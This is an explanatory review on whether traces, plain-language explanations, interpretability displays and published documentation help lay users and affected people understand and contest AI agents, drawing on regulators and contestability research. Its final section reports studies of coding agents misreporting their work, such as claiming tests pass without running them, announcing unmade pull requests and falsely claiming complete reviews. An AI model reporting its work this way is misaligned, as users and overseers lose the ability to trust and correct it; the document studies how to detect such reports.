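# Interpretability tools and public documentation for users of AI agents: do they help people understand and contest what agents do?

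## What it means to understand and to contest an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans the steps towards it and carries them out through software tools (a browser, a payment service, an email account) with little supervision. A chatbot only gives answers, so a wrong price has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent that gets the price wrong may already have paid. Developers, regulators and researchers have proposed several aids to help people without technical training follow what an agent does and object to it: records of its actions, explanations in plain language, displays of what goes on inside the model, and published documents about the product. Whether these aids work has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what "understand" and "contest" mean.

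### From answering to acting

There is no agreed line between a chatbot and an agent. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), offers a usable one. The DRCF brings together the UK's four main digital regulators, and it does not present the paper as policy. On the paper's account, an agent uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting. Searching the web is not enough, since many assistants do that. In a typical product, a language model receives the goal and generates a request to use a tool, such as opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates the next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

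How much this matters to the person who set the task depends on the agent's action-space and its autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes between the two. Action-space covers which systems the agent can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely a human is involved. A person may approve every action, or the agent may run without approval and someone may audit it later. Between these extremes, the agent must ask before significant steps, or only before critical ones such as a large payment.

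Speed makes an agent's actions harder to follow. The DRCF describes a shopping agent that collects personal data from several sources, compares products, accepts the terms, pays, passes data to the delivery firm and sends a confirmation, all more or less at once. A person doing the same shopping would decide on each step separately and could stop at any of them.

### The teacher and the aquarium

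*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented case in which a teacher planning a school trip asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher includes the ages because children's tickets are probably cheaper. The agent gives a price. The teacher looks through the agent's actions, checks the price against the aquarium's website, confirms that it fits the budget and tells the agent to buy. On arrival, the school owes a surcharge because the agent bought every pupil a ticket at the price for state residents, which was wrong for this group.

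"Assumed" is the natural word for what the agent did, and it need not imply that the agent has a mind. The request left a choice open, and the agent's steps settled it one way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the price "task-valid", meaning correct given everything the teacher had typed, but not "user-valid", meaning correct for the teacher's actual circumstances. A better agent would not necessarily have helped, because an agent whose results are always task-valid can still lack a fact that only the user has.

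Noticing the mistake required combining two facts. The aquarium's website showed that the price depends on residency, and the teacher knew, or could have found out, where the pupils lived. A colleague who compared the price with the request would have approved it, and so would a second AI system given the same request and website.

The teacher is a lay user, meaning a person without technical training who hands a task to an agent. If the school passes the surcharge on to families, the parents, who did not use the agent, are affected persons, meaning people who bear the consequences of an agent's action whether or not they chose to use it. They have no trace to read and may not know that an agent was involved.

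Affected persons are easy to overlook because many of the aids are built into products that other people use. The DRCF warns that customers may find it hard to contest an agent's decision to refuse them a refund or to share their data with a third party. It also mentions the insurer Allianz, which uses seven specialised agents to gather evidence and process a single claim for spoiled food. The insurer would hold any record of how those agents reached a result, and the policyholder, who has the strongest reason to read it, would have to ask for it.

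### Three abilities that count as understanding

People who say they understand an agent can mean that its summary was clear, that they could follow its steps, or that nothing surprised them. To test understanding, it helps to define it as a set of abilities that a person can demonstrate.

- **Predicting behaviour.** Give the teacher a new task, say a museum with a discount for local residents, and ask what the agent will do if the request leaves out where the visitors live. Then run the agent and compare.
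- **Finding errors.** Show the teacher some finished tasks, a few of which contain a known mistake, and count how many of the mistakes the teacher finds and how many sound results the teacher wrongly rejects. The second count matters, since somebody who rejects everything will catch every error.
- **Knowing why.** Ask what produced the price. A good answer names the residents' rate and also says what would have changed the result: "if I had written that twelve of them live across the state line, the total would have been higher."

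A person can have one of these three abilities without the other two. A teacher who has used the agent for months may predict that it will usually pick the cheaper rate without knowing why. Someone holding the surcharge bill has found the error without knowing its cause. Someone who has read a good account of this one purchase may still be unable to predict what the agent will do next week. An experiment that measures one of these abilities therefore does not measure the other two.

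In the aquarium case, the teacher needed the second ability before paying and had done a fair amount of work towards it, but nothing showed that residency had been a choice. A trace shows the path the agent took. As Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out, users must still notice for themselves the decisions they did not think to specify, and then work out what the alternatives were. A line reading "selected: child, resident" would be accurate, but it would help only a teacher who wondered what the other options were and what they cost.

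### Three acts that count as contesting

Contesting an agent's action means challenging it so that somebody stops, corrects, reverses or compensates for it. These responses happen at different times and have different requirements.

**Stopping or correcting** an agent comes first, while it is still working or waiting for approval. This requires a pause at the right moment and a control that works. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls the technical part an "oversight layer", which lets a user or someone else intervene in an agent's actions. The teacher's agent waited for an instruction before it bought anything, and one more sentence about residency would have fixed the order, but the teacher didn't understand enough to add it. The agent could have asked about residency, but an agent that asks about every open choice in a long task soon leaves the user with little reason to delegate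 it.

**Reversing** an action means undoing its effects afterwards, here by cancelling the tickets and buying the right ones. This depends less on the agent than on the aquarium's refund terms and how early the teacher finds out. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a confidential email that the recipient has already read. This is one reason IMDA counts reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk.

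**Seeking redress** means complaining, claiming compensation, or appealing to a regulator or court when an action can't be undone or undoing it isn't enough. In the aquarium case, the aquarium charged its published prices, so it probably owes the teacher nothing. The school would have paid the higher price even if the agent had used the right rate from the start. The teacher lost the chance to pick a cheaper outing or ask families for the right amount, plus any penalty for changing the booking on the day. To claim for that loss from the company that supplied the agent, the teacher would need a record showing where the residents' rate came from, but also someone at the company to receive the complaint and a rule that makes the company responsible.

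Even knowing whom to complain to can be hard. The DRCF describes a "many hands problem" in which one company trains the model, another builds the agent around it and a third offers it to customers, so responsibility is spread among them. For a parent with a surcharge to pay, the school is a fourth party.

### The four kinds of aid

A **trace** is the record a user sees of an agent's plan, actions and accompanying comments. It is the aid closest to what happened, and the only one the teacher in the example used.

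**Written explanations** give reasons for an agent's behaviour. Some products write them after the fact. Others provide displayed reasoning, which is the step-by-step text a model produces before it answers, or a summary of that text. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the behaviour, and a fluent explanation can be unfaithful. A useful explanation for the teacher would have been something like "I used the resident price because you did not say where the pupils live".

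**Displays of internal state** come from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. As a neural network processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers, called a trait vector, that tracks a trait such as flattery or toxicity, and show users the trait's strength on a gauge. Such a gauge probably would not have pointed to a ticket rate, though one that tracked uncertainty might have given the teacher a reason to look again.

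**Documents** describe the product or the model in general. The best known is the system card, a developer's published report on a system's abilities, tests and risks. A document could warn that the agent fills gaps in a request without asking, but it cannot describe this teacher's purchase. Documents are the only one of the four aids that an affected person can normally open without an account.

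### What public bodies expect

Regulators have started to ask for these things, mostly in general terms. The fullest British account for consumers is *Agentic AI and consumers*, published in March 2026 by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the regulator for competition and consumer protection. The CMA warns that people who cannot see how an agent reached a decision may struggle to "understand, challenge or seek redress for" an unfair result, which comes close to the distinctions above. It also worries about overreliance, or accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or does not fit one's needs. It suggests that people who delegate for long enough may become worse at spotting errors, or at noticing that a result is not what they would have wanted.

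Its proposed safeguards appear in an imagined example of a personal shopping and finance agent. The business tells customers that it uses an agent and trains the agent to disclose its limitations and any commercial incentives. The agent must get confirmation before high-risk actions. Humans monitor complaints, there is a clear route for resolving them, and the business keeps strong audit logs. Somebody is accountable, and this includes liability "if agent acts outside customer instructions".

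The teacher's case is a hard test for that list. The teacher completed a confirmation step, and audit logs would have recorded the residents' rate correctly. The agent did not act outside its instructions either, because the instructions didn't mention residency. The last safeguard therefore does not settle who bears the loss when an agent fills a gap badly, which is likely to be common because no user can foresee every choice in a task. Disclosure of limitations has the best chance of helping, if it is specific ("I did not check residency") and reaches the user before the payment.

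Singapore's approach is aimed at organisations that deploy agents. The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists "enabling end-user responsibility" as one of the framework's four parts. In the current version, dated May 2026, IMDA's baseline guidance is that organisations should inform users of the agent's range of actions, its access to data and the users' own responsibilities. According to a summary by the legal publisher Conventus Law, customers who interact with an agent should also get a human contact to whom they can escalate a problem, while employees who work with agents should get training. Of these measures, only the human contact bears on contesting what an agent does. The others inform users and put some of the burden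 on them. Knowing exactly which actions the agent could take and which data it could see would not have revealed the residency problem to the teacher.

IMDA is more demanding about the people who supervise agents inside an organisation. It recommends human approval at high-stakes or irreversible steps, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works, for instance by monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. If reviewers approved every request in about two seconds, an auditor would have reason to suspect they were not examining the requests. The CMA's list contains no equivalent check on whether a consumer's confirmation is meaningful.

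In autumn 2026 the British regulators turned to personal agents, which members of the public might use to shop or deal with bills. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement published on 30 October, covers how existing law applies to these agents and how the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom will work together on them. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, takes its main message to be that the law still applies to agents, and in particular to the firms that offer them to consumers. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms launching these products (DRCF, 2026). A week later the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial services.

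Loosemore also notes that the regulators' remit leads them to concentrate on consumers more than on citizens who deal with public services, although a wrong decision about a public service can be far more serious than a wrong ticket and much harder to put right. There is a similar gap for anyone who is affected by an agent but does not use it. A promise to inform "users" does not help them, though legal rights to an explanation of an automated decision, where they exist, cover some of them.

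### Reading the evidence

Researchers who test an aid often ask people whether they liked it, found it clear or trusted the agent more. The answers are useful because people won't read a trace they dislike, but they are poor evidence of understanding. If someone had surveyed the aquarium teacher just after the purchase, the teacher would presumably have reported high satisfaction and trust despite being wrong, because the price was on the website and fitted the budget, and the agent had done as it was told.

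Trust can also grow without understanding. MDDI describes automation bias as the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past, and users can know that a system has been reliable without knowing how it works. Ideally, users would trust an agent more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Suppose that people accept 80 per cent of an agent's correct results and 40 per cent of its faulty ones without an aid, and 90 and 50 per cent with it. Their trust has gone up, but they are no better at telling good results from bad, and they now accept more of the faulty ones. A related measure is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

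So any study should distinguish four outcomes: whether people like an aid, whether they understand the agent better, whether they catch more of its errors, and whether they get a decision changed. An aid that achieves one of these may not achieve the next.

Studies often report the size of a difference as an effect size, written *d* or *g*. To get *d*, take the average score of the group that had the aid, subtract the average of the group that did not, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

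$$d = \frac{\text{average with the aid} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If people without an aid find 5 of 10 planted errors on average, people with it find 6, and the standard deviation is 2 in both groups, then *d* is the difference of 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. (*g* is the same figure with a small correction for small samples.) If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person with the aid does better than about 69 per cent of the people without it. Jacob Cohen's convention calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these are only rough labels. People with the aid still miss 4 of the 10 errors on average, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the errors affect, such as ticket prices or drug doses.

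An effect size also has a margin of uncertainty, which is wide in small studies. With 24 people in each group, a measured *d* of 0.5 is compatible with a true effect from roughly −0.1 (slight harm) to 1.1 (a large benefit). With 200 in each group, the range narrows to about 0.3 to 0.7. An effect size also applies only to what the researchers measured. A *d* of 0.8 on a satisfaction questionnaire is a large effect on satisfaction, but it doesn't show whether the teacher would notice the residents' rate before paying.

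## Arguments about whether explanation makes contestation possible

Behind most demands for traces and explanations there is a short argument. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, put it in one sentence: people who want to challenge a decision meaningfully need some information to understand it, to decide whether to object, and to use as grounds. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

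1. To challenge a decision, a person needs grounds, meaning a reason to think it wrong that the other side has to answer.
2. To have grounds, a person has to know how the decision came about.
3. So a person who gets no explanation cannot challenge the decision.

The second premise is too strong. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a person might object to: an output, the reasoning that led to it, and the model as a whole. Objecting to an output doesn't require an explanation. An applicant can dispute a refused loan whatever the reason for it, and the aquarium teacher needed only the surcharge bill to know that something had gone wrong. But objecting to the reasoning requires knowing what it was. Leofante and colleagues imagine a model that lends only to people in continuous employment and treats any career break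 as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave can attack that rule only after learning that it exists.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions and does not make an explanation a precondition. They add that if a human then decides the case afresh and ignores the machine's output, knowing the machine's reasons may make no practical difference. Explanation is therefore necessary only for disputing how an agent decided, though it is still useful for disputing what it decided. This limit matters because many everyday complaints are about what was decided ("I sent the shoes back and you haven't paid me").

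### What else a challenge needs

Even where explanation is necessary, it may not be enough. In 2019 the Australian government proposed an AI ethics framework that listed contestability as a separate principle, and asked for comments. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published submissions that mentioned contesting, appeals or redress. Taken together, the submissions describe a process in which explanation is one early step. A person learns that a decision has been made and can be challenged, gets an explanation, finds a clear route for objecting, has somebody review the case, and receives a new outcome. Many respondents also wanted the right to contest to be enforceable in law, and wanted redress such as compensation or reversal of the effects.

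The respondents disagreed about who should review decisions. Several insisted on a human reviewer, while the National Australia Bank warned that a human who remakes a decision can introduce bias and inconsistency. None of them described in detail how people would object. Most submissions came from academia and business, so the people most likely to be subject to automated decisions had little input. The study records opinions about what would work.

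In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts how regulation of public-sector AI connects explaining with contesting. The experts sorted 40 cards naming ways to do one or the other, then discussed an algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to detect welfare fraud. The researchers used the interviews to distinguish descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative explanations of why the institution is entitled to decide that way. A claimant might learn which entries raised her fraud score without learning whether those entries ought to count. The experts also thought that an appeal by one person mostly helps that person, and that changing the system takes a group.

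They named three situations in which neither a right to object nor an explanation of the score, however detailed, would help: the system exists to impose sanctions, it disproportionately selects vulnerable people, or the channels outside the courts are hidden or missing.

### Counterfactual explanations and the errors they expose

The best-known proposal for an explanation that people could use in a challenge comes from Wachter and colleagues. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. In the ideal version the change is as small as possible. If $x$ stands for the facts about the person and $f(x)$ for the decision, the task is to find

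$$\text{the } x' \text{ closest to } x \text{ such that } f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Software can search for $x'$ by changing the inputs and observing the output, without anyone interpreting the model's internals, and the result is a sentence that most people can follow. Wachter and colleagues hoped it would help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change next time. A person contesting a decision would learn which data mattered. Otherwise, someone who suspects a mistake might have to check tens of thousands of entries.

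Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are fairly pessimistic about whether counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions. They distinguish contesting from recourse, which means finding out how to get a better decision in future and assumes the present one was right. Advice for recourse varies things a person can change, such as savings, while grounds for a challenge often lie in things they can't change, such as race or age, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. On Huang and Grote's account, information supports a challenge if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it would not win the case.

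Counterfactual explanations work best when they expose a factor that should have played no part in the decision. "If you had been white, we would have interviewed you" may be enough on its own to contest a rejection. Less blatant cases need more evidence. Employers turned down Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. Learning that a better score would have got him an interview would help his case only if he could also show that his illness caused the low score and had no bearing on the work.

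Explanations can also reveal that a generally sound pattern fails for one person, if that person knows enough to notice. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan patient, Yaojun, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the predicted risk would have been lower if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. This gives him a good objection to the prediction, provided he knows how both his diet and his condition affect his iron levels.

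Counterfactuals do worst when the input data is wrong. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage, for example, because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is out of date. If the bank tells her the ratio that would have qualified, she will see that hers is already below it. But nothing guarantees that she gets this counterfactual, because many others are also true, which Huang and Grote call the "Rashomon problem". An organisation that would rather avoid a challenge can pick the least useful one. Checking them all is also hard, since a model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. With three suspect characteristics there are seven combinations to vary, and with ten there are 1,023.

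This literature is mostly about credit scores and hiring filters. An agent built on a language model can simply write a counterfactual statement, and someone would have to rerun the agent with the altered facts to check whether the statement is true.

### A refused refund

Suppose an online shop lets a customer-service agent decide on refunds, and customers must claim within 30 days of purchase. A customer buys a kettle on 10 March and asks for a refund on 2 April, 23 days later. The agent mistakenly uses the date of the customer's earlier order, a toaster bought on 10 February, so it counts 51 days and refuses.

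The shop might explain, "We would have paid you if you had claimed within 30 days." That accurately describes the agent's decision, and here it happens to be a good clue, because a customer who looks up the date will see that something is wrong, though not what. "We would have paid you if you had claimed 21 days earlier" describes the same threshold, but it would lead a customer who only vaguely remembers the date to conclude that the claim was late. "We would have paid you if you were a premium member" may also be true, but it wouldn't help the customer spot the mistake.

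Suppose the shop sends a record instead: "Purchase date used: 10 February. Source: order for one toaster." The customer can see the mistake and prove it with an old email, and the shop can correct the date and run the request again. But if the record lists forty fields, the customer may not realise that the date was the one that mattered. The counterfactual identifies the date as the problem and the record shows which date the agent used, so the customer is best off with both, assuming the record is true.

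Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a more general reason for wanting more than a counterfactual. Suppose the shop shows the customer an almost identical request that it did pay. If the two requests deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake could be the payment rather than the refusal. They prove results of this kind for three common explanation methods. An explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition shows at most that there is an error somewhere near the person's case, which isn't enough to overturn the decision.

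They propose three kinds of evidence that would be enough, or could be:

- Wrong facts about the person, if the right facts would reverse the decision. The toaster's date is an example.
- Relevant facts that the system never considered, such as a photograph of a kettle that arrived cracked, if the shop takes back faulty goods after 30 days.
- Disagreement among equally good models. Say the shop could just as reasonably have used any of ten models, of which six refuse the refund and four pay it. Whichever answer is right, at least four of the ten are wrong, so a model drawn at random from the set has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about this customer.

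One could imitate the last of these by giving an agent the same request ten times, but every run might read the toaster's date. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that the organisation wants to follow its own rules and will yield to good evidence. Huang and Grote assume that the two sides' interests conflict, which seems the safer assumption about a shop that saves money on every refusal.

### Systems that take counter-reasons

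So far the customer only receives information. Leofante and colleagues want the customer to be able to supply grounds for contesting a decision, and the system to be able to revise the decision in response. They propose using computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a graph. Each node is a statement, and an arrow from one statement to another means that the first attacks the second. In a simple version, a statement is accepted if nothing attacks it or if all its attackers have been rejected, and it is rejected if any accepted statement attacks it.

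In the refund case, the graph starts with "pay the refund" and an argument that attacks it, "the claim is late". Nothing attacks the lateness argument, so it is accepted and the refund is rejected. The customer then adds "the kettle order is dated 10 March", which attacks the lateness argument. Nothing attacks this new argument, so the lateness argument is rejected and the refund is accepted. If the shop objects that the 10 March order was for a different kettle, the refund is rejected again until the customer answers.

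Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, apply the idea to language models. The language model drafts the arguments and links each one to its source text, and a separate program uses fixed rules to work out the conclusion. In their medical example, a system recommends a drug because it suits the patient's condition and works well. When a physician adds that this patient has a contraindication, the program recalculates, and the recommendation can change to avoiding the drug. The physician has changed the basis of the decision, not only commented on an explanation of it.

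The program works out what follows from the statements but does not check whether they are true. A customer could enter a false date, and a shop could make its own statements impossible to attack, so someone still has to examine the evidence and decide who may add which statements. Both Leofante and colleagues and Vasileiou and colleagues argue for a research programme and do not report trials with users. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting arguments would take longer than working alone. For a kettle, a form with the question "Is this the right order?" would probably work as well.

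### Objections and replies

The person harmed by an error has to do the work of contesting it. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, argue that individual rights in privacy law have long put an unreasonable burden on the average person. In a hypothetical case, an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds of £20, the shop explains every refusal perfectly, and one customer in twenty objects and wins. The shop repays £1,000 and keeps £19,000. The customers who object will tend to be those with time and confidence, and the shop can now say that the others had all the information and chose not to complain.

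Defenders of explanation reply that others can share the work of contesting decisions. Some of the Australian submissions proposed group actions, or letting other bodies contest on a person's behalf. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. The number is limited because outsiders could otherwise use the answers to reconstruct the model or extract private data. Huang and Grote admit that this is expensive and leave open how much cost is tolerable. Such support would help the customers who object, but the other 950 would not get their money back unless one successful challenge obliged the shop to correct every similar case.

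Another objection is that information is useless to people who have no power to act on it. Edwards and Veale call the resulting illusion of remedy the "transparency fallacy". If the customer spots the toaster's date but can report it only to the same agent, which has no authority to reopen a case, knowing the date doesn't help her. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that organisations can earn deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice, so a fair-looking process could even leave her worse off by persuading her to drop a good claim. One reply is that this is a reason to give customers more power, not to withhold information, and that a regulator or consumer group could use a thousand such records even if no single customer could. That seems right, but it implies that explanation alone is not enough.

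The most radical objection is that other measures would protect people better. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale fear that the search for a right to an explanation may be "at best distracting". They see more promise in privacy by design, impact assessments and certification. Elsewhere they add judicial review and agencies that act for users in controlling how systems are designed. Liability is another such measure. If the shop owed double the price for every wrongful refusal that an auditor found, it would have a strong reason to make the agent match the product to the order before refusing. That check would protect all 1,000 customers, including those who never read their emails. This objection is hard to answer when errors are frequent, similar and individually small.

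This argument is weaker where the error depends on something only the affected person knows. No audit before launch would have found Yaojun's thalassaemia or the home addresses of the teacher's pupils. Huang and Grote add that approaches which leave everything to experts and institutions take away people's agency in decisions about their own lives. Liability also requires evidence that the agent read the wrong date, which is much easier to provide with a record.

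### What the arguments predict

Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, argues that rules requiring explanations are unlikely to achieve their aim until researchers know how explanations change what people know and can then do. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers who use AI systems and listed 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people take based on it, from messaging a colleague to trusting the system more. The list is a starting point because a designer can use it to state in advance what an explanation should lead people to do, and then check whether they do it. The study did not interview the patients and pupils whom the decisions affect.

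The arguments above yield several predictions that could turn out false:

- If explanation is necessary, people who have a route of appeal but no explanation should get fewer wrong decisions reversed than people who have both.
- People should find wrong input data more often from a record of the data than from a counterfactual. For a factor that should have played no part, the counterfactual should do better.
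- A good explanation should increase challenges to wrong decisions more than challenges to right ones.
- People who can enter counter-reasons that the system must process should correct more errors in the same time than people who can only read an explanation.
- Where the reviewer cannot reopen a case, explanations should leave the number of reversals unchanged, even if people rate the process as fairer.
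- If the burden objection is right, explanations should mainly benefit people with time, education or a helper, and a shop that looks for its own errors should repay more customers than one that explains each refusal and waits.

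## Tests of whether an agent's records and explanations are true

The record that revealed the toaster's date helps the customer only if it is true. Users see an agent's work partly through logs that software kept and partly through text that a language model wrote about the work. The two can look alike on a screen, but they go wrong in different ways.

### How the account reaches the user

When the refund agent in our example looks up the customer's order, software logs the request to the shop's database and the reply, which is the toaster order of 10 February. The model then generates reasoning, and perhaps a comment for the customer such as "Checking whether your claim is in time". A product that displays reasoning may show only a shortened version, produced in a further step. At the end, the model writes a report: "I checked your order, and the claim is outside the 30-day limit."

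| Layer | What produces it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and results | Software, as each call happens | The agent sent this request and received this reply |
| Comments and reasoning | The model, during the work | The model generated this text at this point |
| Summary of the reasoning | Usually a model, afterwards | What the summarising step kept |
| Final report | The model, at the end | What the user was told |

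The toaster appears only in the first layer, the software's log of calls. Software logs a call because it has just made one, but a model can generate "I checked your order" whether or not any call took place. In a dispute, the customer should ask for the log, and a reviewer should check the statements in the other layers against it.

The log shows that the agent used the toaster order, but not why. It also exists only if somebody set up the software to keep it, and Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate steps.

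### Agents' reports compared with their logs

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because developers have shared recordings of their sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls from SWE-chat, a public collection of such recordings. They compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final message to the developer. A language model split the plans and messages into single steps and claims, and the researchers sorted these and the tool calls into six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing.

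In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents abandoned 27.7 per cent of the planned steps on average. But how far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code, so a dropped step alone gives a user little reason to suspect a mistake.

The final messages referred to only 9.4 per cent of the actions in the log, but this figure mostly reflects how short the messages are. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated the twelve settings files" would count as one action. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical message made four claims, so a message of that length would cover about 7 per cent of the actions even if every claim were accurate.

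Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift back towards the plan. Write $R$, $P$ and $L$ for the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log, and $\text{LCS}$ for the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order, gaps allowed. Their index is

$$\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, but instead reads, writes and writes again. If it reports reading, writing and executing, the index is the report's match with the plan (3/3) minus its match with the log (2/3), or about 0.33. A positive index means that the report fits the plan better than the work. Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, but the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55). Part of that correlation comes from how the index is calculated. When every planned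 step appears in the log in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the index cannot be positive. But the calculation doesn't force the index to be positive when agents depart from their plans, so the tendency of reports to follow the plan instead of the work is probably real, though weaker than the correlation suggests.

The individual cases are easier to interpret. In one report, the agent claimed "All tests pass", but the log showed only text searches through the test files and no test runs. In another, the agent announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log contained no command that could have created one. The study can't establish how common such claims are, because the language model used to judge them was too lenient. On a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67 per cent, while a human coder accepted 36 per cent. The researchers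 draw no conclusion from the model's verdicts.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports from the same collection against the preceding records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37 per cent. They also examined a separate set of 339 such claims, from cases where a developer had objected and the agent had then corrected itself. Of these, 69 per cent overstated success. One agent reported a fix that would ensure a database's tables existed, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the developer complained, and the code turned out to discard every instruction it was supposed to run.

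Resolving problems like this took developers 4.3 further messages on average, and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Developers are unusually well placed to notice such problems because they can see whether a server starts, while the kettle customer has no equivalent test.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared what agents said they had reviewed with the files they had opened. They gave twelve models review jobs, such as vetting a payments service before release, and counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. Even by that generous standard, agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, left the gap out of their reports in 213 and disclosed it in 152. Nobody had obstructed the agents or told them to hide anything,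 and the instructions asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Runs in which agents falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs in which they opened every file.

An insurer's claims agent might easily tell a policyholder, "I have reviewed all your documents." The policyholder would have trouble disproving this, but software could check it by counting the files the agent opened.

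An agent's admission that it failed or left something out ("I did not check residency") seems to deserve more trust than a report of success ("I checked everything"). In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, all nine reports that conflicted with the record had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that disclosed partial completion or failure conflicted with it, though with only 21 such reports, their true error rate could still exceed 10 per cent.

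A program can use the log to do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a report into claims and compares each with the records. It scored 93 out of 100 against the researchers' labels, on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same underlying model scored about 80 when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The judge in the other study was lenient, which is a good reason to validate any such checker before users rely on it.

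### Turning a trace into an explanation

A checker finds false statements, but it doesn't give a lay user an account to read. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a way to produce one that stays tied to the log:

1. Software converts the raw trace into a standard sequence, separating what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
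2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time.
3. For each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent's next action treats as settled, and what evidence supports them, with a pointer to the exact place in the trace.
4. Fixed rules discard proposals whose pointers don't hold up, then label each requirement. If the agent moved on without any evidence, the label is "ungrounded". Other labels mark evidence that was available but that the agent did not act on.
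5. A language model turns this structured report into a short narrative, under instructions to add nothing from outside it.

The researchers tried this on 548 traces of three agents answering questions from two benchmarks, GAIA, which sets tasks for general assistants, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The first agent alternated between reasoning and using tools (ReAct). The second planned, acted and reflected in a loop. The third was the agent behind TRAIL, an existing set of published traces, and its traces in this study covered only GAIA.

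In one baseline, a language model filled in the same structured report from a single prompt, and the framework's narrator wrote it up. In the other, a model explained the raw trace directly.

For 32 traces, a human annotator filled in the report by hand. On average, the framework's reports matched 81.6% of the hand-made entries, and the single-prompt reports matched 6.1%. This gap overstates what a reader would gain, because the reports follow the framework's own form and one wrong detail makes a whole entry count as wrong. When annotators compared the finished narratives with the original traces, they judged all 32 narratives from the full framework at least partly faithful. They judged the same of 27 of the 31 narratives based on single-prompt reports.

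Asking a chatbot to explain a log directly, which many people would try first, did much worse. Annotators rejected 12 of 26 narratives produced this way as unfaithful, and the model failed to produce any narrative for 99 of the 548 traces, even with 20 attempts each.

Annotators scored the explanations and no end users took part, so the results don't show whether a customer or a teacher would understand an agent better or catch more of its mistakes. Vineis and colleagues also used a language model to rate a larger set of narratives. Among the narratives that people had also rated, it flagged only 11 of the 33 they had rated poorly overall.

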